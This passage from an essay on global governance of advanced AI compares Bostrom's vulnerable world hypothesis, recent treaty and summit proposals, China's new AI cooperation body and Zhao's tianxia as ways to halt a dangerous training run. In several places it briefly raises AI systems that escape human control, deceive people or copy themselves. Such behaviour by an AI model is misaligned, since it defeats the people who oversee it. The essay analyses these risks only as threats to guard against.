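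His most distinctive reason is that one organisation might gain a decisive lead in AI and use it to stop everyone else from catching up. This route needs no agreement among states. It resembles James Burnham's proposal in the 1940s that the United States use its monopoly of the atomic bomb to impose a world government. The United States had that monopoly for four years and did not use it this way, so a decisive lead isn't enough unless the leader is also willing to exploit it.

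### The urn of inventions

Fourteen years later, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than wise policy.

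His main example begins with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose Szilard had found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass in the world, and they could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it. Sooner or later, some of the people who wanted to destroy a city would have done so.

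The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features:

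- Governments cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are involved.
- People and states have many different motives. Self-interest is a substantial motive for many of them, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

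Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He then distinguishes several ways a technology could be a black ball.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Bombs made of glass, metal and a battery |
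| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer |
| 2b | Very many people each do a little damage for their own benefit | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3 |
| 0 | Even well-coordinated people go ahead because they misjudge the risk | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

AI could fit more than one of these types. A system that taught anyone to make a deadly virus would be a Type 1 danger, and Bostrom lists AI among the possible sources of Type 2a. Another of his examples fits AI developers particularly well. He imagines that the scientists building the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1 per cent chance that it would set fire to the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to be sure. They would have liked to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would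 not wait.

Suppose a careful AI company estimates that its next system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a careless rival's system has a 5 per cent chance. If building first would make the rival give up, the careful company can reduce the danger by doing so. But if the rival builds its system anyway and the risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is nearly 6 per cent (1 − 0.99 × 0.95). Everyone would be safest if neither company built its system, but each can only decide for itself.

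### Watching everyone and governing every state

Bostrom considers four possible ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He rejects a halt to all new technology as unrealistic and ruinous, though he favours slowing down the most dangerous kinds. He also doubts that changing people's motives would help much against Type 1 dangers.

Suppose a new weapon lets one person kill at least a million people, but the true number could be anywhere from a million to eight billion. Getting from a million to eight billion takes about thirteen doublings. If the true number is equally likely to fall within any of them, halving the number of would-be killers prevents disaster in only about one case in thirteen. That cuts the risk by about 8 per cent, in line with Bostrom's suggestion of 5 or 10 per cent.

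That leaves preventive policing and global governance. The policing would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million might be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of 8.3 billion people, that would be more than 8,300. If each of them could destroy a city and the police stopped 99 per cent, at least 83 cities would still be destroyed.

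To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could watch every cell. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record all the time. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and alerts a "freedom officer" to anything suspicious. The officer can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own.

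Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of global economic output if the cost fell to about 140 dollars per person a year. For today's population, that would be roughly 1.2 trillion dollars, less than half of what governments spend on their armed forces. The 140 dollars illustrates what might become affordable, not what the system would cost now. Bostrom adds that the system might even save money by reducing ordinary crime.

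Domestic surveillance would not stop governments from attacking one another, and a government might refuse to watch its citizens. Bostrom compares such a government, even an otherwise admirable one that respects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. An effective world authority could overrule it. To prevent a nuclear first strike, the authority could order every state to dismantle its weapons and send inspectors to check, or it could keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated.

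This authority need not govern schools or taxes, and it need not be legitimate. Bostrom writes that, for his argument, it would suffice if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, an arrangement Kant would have called a universal monarchy.

### The nuclear argument again

Much of this repeats what the nuclear one-worldists argued after 1945.

| Step | The atomic bomb | A black ball |
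|---|---|---|
| States cannot protect their people | No state can stop a major nuclear attack | No state can stop a disaster that begins in another country's laboratory |
| The danger keeps returning | A small yearly risk of war adds up | Every new invention is another draw from the urn |
| Ordinary treaties are too weak | A few hidden bombs could decide a war | One state that fails to police its people endangers everybody |
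| The remedy | A world authority over the weapons | A world authority, and close surveillance of individuals |

Bostrom's argument is stronger than theirs in one respect but less certain in another, because it concerns inventions that may never exist, while Einstein was writing about a weapon that had already destroyed two cities. If the yearly risk of war never falls, even a small risk makes war almost certain eventually. But people could draw from Bostrom's urn of possible inventions forever without finding a black ball if it doesn't contain one.

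His argument is stronger against people who reject the domestic analogy because they think states are less vulnerable than persons. With a Type 1 technology, a single person could threaten even the largest country, so states would be as vulnerable as Hobbes's individuals, and to far more attackers.

Bostrom also uses the Cold War as evidence. Both superpowers accepted that they might destroy each other by accident, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He concludes that the world can't count on reaching an agreement after a danger becomes obvious, especially if it has only days to react, so it might have to build its surveillance system beforehand and leave it on standby. But the same history is at least as good evidence for Morgenthau's view that a remedy can be necessary and still out of reach.

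### A cure that might be permanent

Bostrom acknowledges the drawbacks of his remedies, but only very briefly. Surveillance could help a despot defeat any rebellion, and it could help an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. He wants to use it only against acts that nearly everyone condemns. But whoever controls the cameras decides whether to look for people assembling bombs or people printing leaflets.

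Kant thought a soulless despotism would eventually collapse into anarchy, but Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance, and perhaps the means to control people's minds, might last forever.

Even a well-meaning singleton could make a mistake that no rival could correct. When one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, others can overtake it, its people can leave, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. In the 1480s the king of Portugal turned down Christopher Columbus, who later found a sponsor in Spain. If one government had ruled all of Europe, the first refusal might have been final. The example also shows that rivalry can do harm, since Bostrom suggests that the ships that took Europeans across the ocean were a black ball for many of the peoples they reached.

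Bostrom's remedy also does not match the harm it is meant to prevent. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, more than twice his threshold for devastation, and Europe recovered. A permanent world tyranny would by definition leave no chance of recovery. It therefore makes sense to accept a serious risk of one only to prevent something close to extinction, or a disaster that would keep recurring. Bostrom describes a version of his hypothesis about existential catastrophes, but his main version sets the bar much lower.

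### Less drastic remedies

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom accepts that narrower measures give some protection. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a machine for it, and laboratories that handle dangerous germs could run background checks on their staff.

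Societies can also become more resilient, so that an attack does less harm. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that as more people learn to build AI systems, it gets harder to keep dangerous abilities out of them, so societies should prepare to avoid, resist and repair the damage. If hospitals could produce a vaccine within weeks and public buildings filtered their air, a virus that would have been a black ball might be only a grey one, and nobody would have to wear a camera.

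Resilience works best against misuse that people can survive and learn from. It would help much less against a nuclear first strike, or against a superintelligent AI that had escaped human control and could anticipate the defences. The case for some authority above the state is therefore strongest for a few extreme dangers. An agency that dealt only with those would need far less power than Bostrom's general remedy requires.

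### Treaties, joint projects and inspectors

The main international proposals of 2025 and 2026 are all narrower than that remedy. One of the strictest came in late 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Because the members would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and check how they were used.

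*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute, goes further. It argues that countries should be prepared, as a last resort, to destroy a data centre that breaks the ban, even in a country that never signed. Kant did not allow states to force others under a common law, but in 1797 he accepted that where no such law exists, a state may act first against a neighbour whose power has grown threatening. Yudkowsky and Soares could use that argument, but any government that wanted to bomb a competitor could use it too.

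Governments could build the most advanced AI together instead of banning it. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill suggested in 2025 that such a project could learn from Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Voting power depended on investment, and the American share began at about 61 per cent. A joint project formally takes little authority from states, because they can stay out. But if it gained a decisive lead, it could become a singleton that most of the world had never agreed to. If the American share were like that in Intelsat, China would have the same reason to distrust the project that Stalin had to distrust an atomic agency in 1946.

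An inspection body would have less power, because it would check other people's AI without owning any. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the European Commission asked UN members in September to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems passed certain levels of ability. Two days later, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, urged the Security Council to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also called for systems of evaluation and verification.

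The obvious model for international control of AI is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The inspectors can't force their way in, but if a country refuses them, the agency can report it to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a punishment. AI would be easier to inspect in one respect, since the largest training runs need huge data centres that use a great deal of electricity. But a thief can copy a finished AI model, which is impossible with uranium.

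### The declarations of November 2026

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on minimum standards, tests and safeguards for the most advanced systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He did not say what the overseers could do to a country that ignored them. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to do most of the work.

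A week after the Barbados summit, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People must be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check on them, and AI must serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish draft standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

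Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China, which are members of the G20. That will be difficult, because in September President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, wants every country to act at once. Each would license AI systems, halt work on AI that improves itself and bar companies that break basic safety rules from its market.

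Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law. Aguirre's approach of passing national laws first seems better, because a country with a large market can put pressure on companies without waiting for the United States or China, and it can still negotiate in the meantime. But national laws can't stop a foreign government from building a dangerous system for its own use.

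The Paris Call of 9 November transfers the least authority, since national authorities would supervise everything agreed in it. Six countries signed at first, including France and Canada. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, with Britain and Japan among the additions. AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, promising to disclose known risks, support independent testing where appropriate and make sure they can shut down the models they control. Governments and companies also agreed to work on common testing methods and share warnings.

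Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The American treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

### Which of these resemble Kant's league?

None of these proposals would create a world state, because every country would keep its own army and decide when to use it.

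| Proposal | What it would move above the state | Nearest older plan |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Binding limits on AI training, with checks on chips | Saint-Pierre's federation, whose princes kept their armies and punished defiance together |
| A joint project like Intelsat | Ownership of the most advanced AI | The American plan of 1946 for an atomic agency |
| The inspection body in the September call | Standards and verification | Kant's league, with inspectors added |
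| Guterres's framework | Common rules and oversight, with powers still undecided | Kant's league, unless the overseers can punish |
| The Manchester Compact | Shared principles and standards | Kant's league |
| The Paris Call | Nothing | A looser version of Kant's league |

The Manchester Compact and the Paris Call resemble Kant's league most closely, since members would join freely and nobody could force them to keep their commitments. The Paris Call is looser because it has no permanent congress where one member could bring a complaint against another. It also includes companies alongside governments, which Kant never considered. He expected his league to grow around a powerful republic. The United States is the obvious candidate for that role today, but its president has refused it.

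That refusal does more harm to a league against dangerous AI than it would to a league against war. Norway and the Netherlands can be at peace with each other by promising not to fight, whatever other countries do, but promising not to build a superintelligence makes them hardly any safer while American and Chinese companies keep trying. Even a small league can usefully share warnings and test results. A halt, however, would need the few countries able to build such a system, and would depend much less on the other 190.

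## Would tianxia be a better model for world control of AI?

Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a halt on dangerous AI from an authority it thinks the other controls. Tianxia might make a common rule easier to accept, because Zhao promises every country a place in the system, a share of the gains and freedom to keep its own values. But the authority would also need the power to stop a country that refused to obey.

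In his 2008 essay for *Debating China's Future*, Zhao proposed putting some dangerous technology under world control. His tianxia system would control common spaces and things that countries fight over, including energy, food, water, the environment and weapons of mass destruction.

AI is not on that list, but Zhao has since named it among the problems a world constitution should deal with, and in 2022 he published a short book about it. Zhou, in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, mentions a vague impression that Chinese philosophy may struggle with the questions AI raises. The main difficulty with using tianxia to control AI is that AI needs to be both shared and restricted, which has little to do with tianxia being Chinese. Zhao's list includes both water and weapons, which need opposite treatment. A fair authority would make sure every country had water, but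 it would be a disaster if every country had a nuclear bomb. Sometimes the same AI system needs both treatments, since a model that helps a chemist in Lagos design a medicine may also help a terrorist design a poison.

### Stopping a training run

Suppose a government is training a very large AI system. Scientists elsewhere think there is a 1 per cent chance that the system will escape human control and do catastrophic damage. The government thinks the danger is negligible, wants the system for its economy and its army, and refuses to stop. The training will finish in two months.

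A tianxia system and Bostrom's global authority, which would be a singleton if nobody could challenge it, would handle this differently.

| | Tianxia | Bostrom's global authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises a halt? | The world government, or in Zhao's later scheme a public vote that expert committees can block | Whoever controls the authority, possibly a single superpower |
| What may inspectors see? | "Social and political conditions", with no stated limit | Whatever they need to see to prevent a disaster, including private life |
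| What force is available? | A punitive expedition in the Zhou design, undecided in the modern version | Enough to overcome any state |
| How can the state appeal? | To the government that condemned it, or by revolt | The argument does not require any procedure |

Bostrom's authority would clearly be better at stopping the training. Tianxia looks gentler, but partly because Zhao has left so much undecided.

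### Who gives the order?

Zhao's later scheme would be slow to order a halt, because its committees can only veto. If the scientists on one committee discovered the danger, the training would continue until they won a public vote, and the humanities scholars on the other committee could then delay the halt further.

The scheme would work much better if the government needed approval before it began training. Either committee could then delay the project, and both together could stop it, so delays would protect the public instead of the developer.

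Chinese and Western scientists have already recommended something similar. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a 2023 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior researchers from both sides. The statement recommends "red lines" and the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crosses one, along with all its copies. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross these lines.

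This is good evidence for Zhao's compatible universalism, because people from very different political systems arrived at a common rule without either side converting the other. The agreement covers only a few extreme dangers, however. Wasil and Durgin also quote a Chinese security standard for generative AI. It tells companies to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves, a concern an American regulator would share. But it also lists among the main risks content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

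A world authority with a general power to stop "dangerous" AI could therefore become a censor. Zhao wants legitimacy to rest on the people's heart, meaning their willing allegiance. Appealing to it would make the problem worse, since officials could claim that the world's peoples wanted harmful opinions suppressed. It would be safer for the constitution to limit the authority to a short list of cross-border dangers, such as help with biological weapons and systems that escape human control.

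### What may inspectors see?

The largest training runs are hard to hide. Suppose the law forbids any run of more than 10²⁷ calculations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice. A data centre with 500,000 chips would do 2 × 10²⁰ calculations a second and reach the limit in about 58 days. If each chip and its cooling needed 1.4 kilowatts, the site would draw 700 megawatts, which exceeds the average demand of half a million American homes.

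A satellite could spot a site like that. But the chips there might be running an existing model for customers instead of training a new one, and inspectors could not tell which without access to the machines or their records. The government could reasonably fear that inspectors with such access would steal its work.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, addresses a similar problem by letting any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory at short notice. The host may cover up sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, but only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's executive council can block the inspection. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, so even a well-designed right of inspection may do little if governments are reluctant to accuse one another.

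Under the Zhou design, the world government could supervise conditions inside a sub-state, but the sub-state ran its own economy. A data centre is part of the economy, so both the world government and the sub-state could cite the design to claim authority over it. Zhao includes energy among the shared resources, which could help, because an authority that controlled the electricity supply could stop the training without sending soldiers. But workers at the power station would have to be willing to obey that authority rather than their own government.

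Kant's republics might be easier to check than tianxia's members. According to the Berggruen Institute's *How to Digitalize Confucianism on a Planetary Scale*, Kant hoped for peace among constitutional states partly because they are more predictable. They are also more likely to have newspapers to which an engineer can report a secret data centre, and courts that may protect her afterwards. Tianxia doesn't require its members to have either, so its inspectors would have to uncover more violations themselves.

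A trained model fits on a portable drive and needs far fewer machines to run than to train. If it can help people make a deadly virus, watching the large buildings where models are trained is no longer enough. The authority would have to stop every copy from reaching the wrong person, which would again require the close surveillance of individuals that Bostrom describes. A people with strong privacy laws would have to change them, despite Zhao's promise that it could keep its own norms. Nothing in the six-part Zhou design would limit what a world government did with the surveillance recordings.

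### What force is available?

An air raid could destroy the data centre, but it might not end the project. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor near Baghdad because Israel believed Iraq would use it to make bombs. Iraq then started a larger secret programme, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. A government that lost one data centre might build several smaller ones underground.

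Nobody could safely bomb a data centre in the United States or China, since both have nuclear weapons. Zhao's 2008 proposal would remove this obstacle by first bringing everyone's weapons of mass destruction under world control. That order is logical, but it means nobody could enforce a limit on AI until the world had done what the Baruch Plan failed to do in 1946. Bostrom's authority would face the same difficulty in gaining power.

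Advanced AI could also upset the balance that Zhao admires, which relies on lords combining their armies against the king, because AI systems may not add up the way armies do. Three states whose systems can each break into ordinary computer networks might be unable, even together, to break into one defended by a much better system. If the unwilling state finished its training and gained such a lead, the others might be unable to combine against it.

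The world government could try to prevent this by keeping the most capable AI for itself. It could then police the sub-states much more easily, but they could no longer overthrow it if it became unjust, so tianxia would have become a singleton.

### How can the state appeal?

The unwilling government may be right that its system is harmless, so it needs somewhere to appeal. In the Zhou design, the only judge would be the world government that had accused it. An independent court would be much fairer, but if training continued during the appeal, it might finish before the court ruled.

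It is usually better to halt a run first and hear the appeal afterwards. Suppose each halt costs a state 1 billion dollars while the court considers the case, and only one halted run in ten is dangerous. If that run continued, it would have a 1 per cent chance of doing 10 trillion dollars of damage. Ten halts would then cost 10 billion dollars and avoid an expected loss of 100 billion. The authority could pay full compensation to the nine states whose runs it halted wrongly, and the world would still be much better off.

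Compensation would also give officials a reason to avoid false alarms, as long as it came out of their own budget. It would not help if officials acted in bad faith, for example by stopping one country's project so that a favoured rival could finish first. Judges who could dismiss officials for this would be a useful safeguard, but they would need someone to enforce their orders, and neither Zhao's account nor Bostrom's argument includes an enforcer.

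### Would shared gains make a refusal less likely?

Tianxia has more to offer before a state refuses to follow the rules. If a few powers write them, other governments may suspect those powers of trying to keep a valuable technology for themselves. Under tianxia, every country would belong to the system that made the rules. A government could still refuse, but it would lose one of its better excuses, that outsiders wrote the rules for their own benefit.

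Zhao's principle of Confucian improvement, under which each party gains if and only if the other does, could help too. In the example, suppose the finished system would be worth 10 to the state that builds it but would expose everyone else to a risk equivalent to losing 20. Stopping the project fails Zhao's test because the state loses 10. If the others pay the state 12 to stop, it ends up 2 better off and they end up 8 better off, so stopping passes the test.

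A government that receives 12 for abandoning one dangerous project has a good reason to start another. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two modern reactors if it froze its production of plutonium. The deal broke down in 2002, with each side accusing the other of breaking it, and North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons. The payments were still useful, because the freeze had slowed its plutonium programme for eight years.

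It would be better to reward every country that stays within the limits, whether or not it has threatened to break them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty tries to do this by promising help with peaceful nuclear energy to members that forgo nuclear weapons. A tianxia system could give all its members access to safe AI models and the computers to run them, and withdraw that access from any member that trained a forbidden model. Countries that could never train such a model would gain the most. The bargain would be much less attractive to a government that wanted AI to be stronger than its rivals, because access shared with them would give it no advantage.

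Tianxia would make local autonomy easier to protect. One country could ban chatbots from its classrooms while another used them as teachers, and the world authority would have no reason to interfere with either. Bostrom's authority could also allow such choices, but under tianxia the sub-states would have a constitutional claim to make them. This is an advantage over a bare singleton, though a federation could offer the same guarantee.

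### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has recently founded an organisation that offers some of these things. Premier Li Qiang announced it in July 2025, according to Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

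Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, Xinhua reported from a foreign ministry briefing. China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)), making China the first country to do so. The agreement needs only three ratifications to come into force.

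Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes the agreement article by article. Any state may apply to join, and a council of member states approves applications. Members contribute to the budget on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. The organisation's functions include helping countries develop AI, matching those that need technology with those that can supply it, and coordinating technical standards and rules. A member can leave with at least a year's notice.

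The council tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 38 countries ratified the agreement, at least 26 would have to attend, and if only 26 voted, 18 votes would be enough. The other members could therefore outvote even China, the host, whereas a General Assembly majority cannot overrule a permanent member of the Security Council on the use of force. But none of the functions that Magliveras lists would let the council inspect a data centre or order anyone to stop a training run. The agreement also covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep a dangerous project outside the organisation by putting it under its army.

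The Chinese government has tried to reassure countries on this point. CCTV News (2026) described the organisation as a platform for exchange and cooperation that is based on sovereign equality and will place no unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. The government in the example would almost certainly consider a halt an unnecessary constraint.

Shortly before the signing, Guey and colleagues compared the planned organisation with fourteen other AI agreements and institutions. They found no established multilateral body that was open to any sovereign state, set no test of values or type of government, and put development first in its programme. This combination is close to what Zhao means by including peoples without converting them. The Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, ties membership to shared values of human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

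They also scored how much each document emphasises different principles. They added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted those for rights and safety. China's organisation came out at +2 and the EU's AI Act at −2. The index is rough, because a body that fully emphasised all five principles would score 3 − 2 = 1, the same as one that cared only about development. Subtracting safety also treats it as the opposite of sovereignty and development, but a country with no laboratories of its own has as much reason as any other to want protection from a dangerous AI.

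The organisation's supporters often describe it in the language of worldness. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives the organisation's aim as the healthy development of AI "for the benefit of all humanity". Guterres said at the opening of the Shanghai conference that "all humanity" must shape a technology that will shape its future, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He then added that every nation needs a seat at the table, which is a different idea because a nation's seat goes to its government.

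By Zhao's standard, the organisation works by ordinary agreement between states. Governments sign a treaty, send representatives to the council and may leave, much as in the congress Kant proposed in 1797. Zhao's complaint about the United Nations would also apply to this council. China proposed the organisation, provided its headquarters and ratified first, which brings it close to being what Debray called a federator.

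The number of signatures gives some support to Zhao's belief in attraction. Within four months, 38 governments, including Brazil and Laos, had signed up to an order that promised shared benefits and left their political systems alone. But they had to give up very little, so their willingness to sign is poor evidence that they would let inspectors into their military data centres.

The organisation could still take on harder work. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, which expects the organisation to coordinate the classification of risks from large models and joint responses to cross-border AI attacks. The institute also thinks that China and the United States could still cooperate on the risk of models helping people make biological weapons. If China let foreign experts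 test its most capable models for that risk, it would give up some control over a technology it values, and other governments would have a better reason to do the same.
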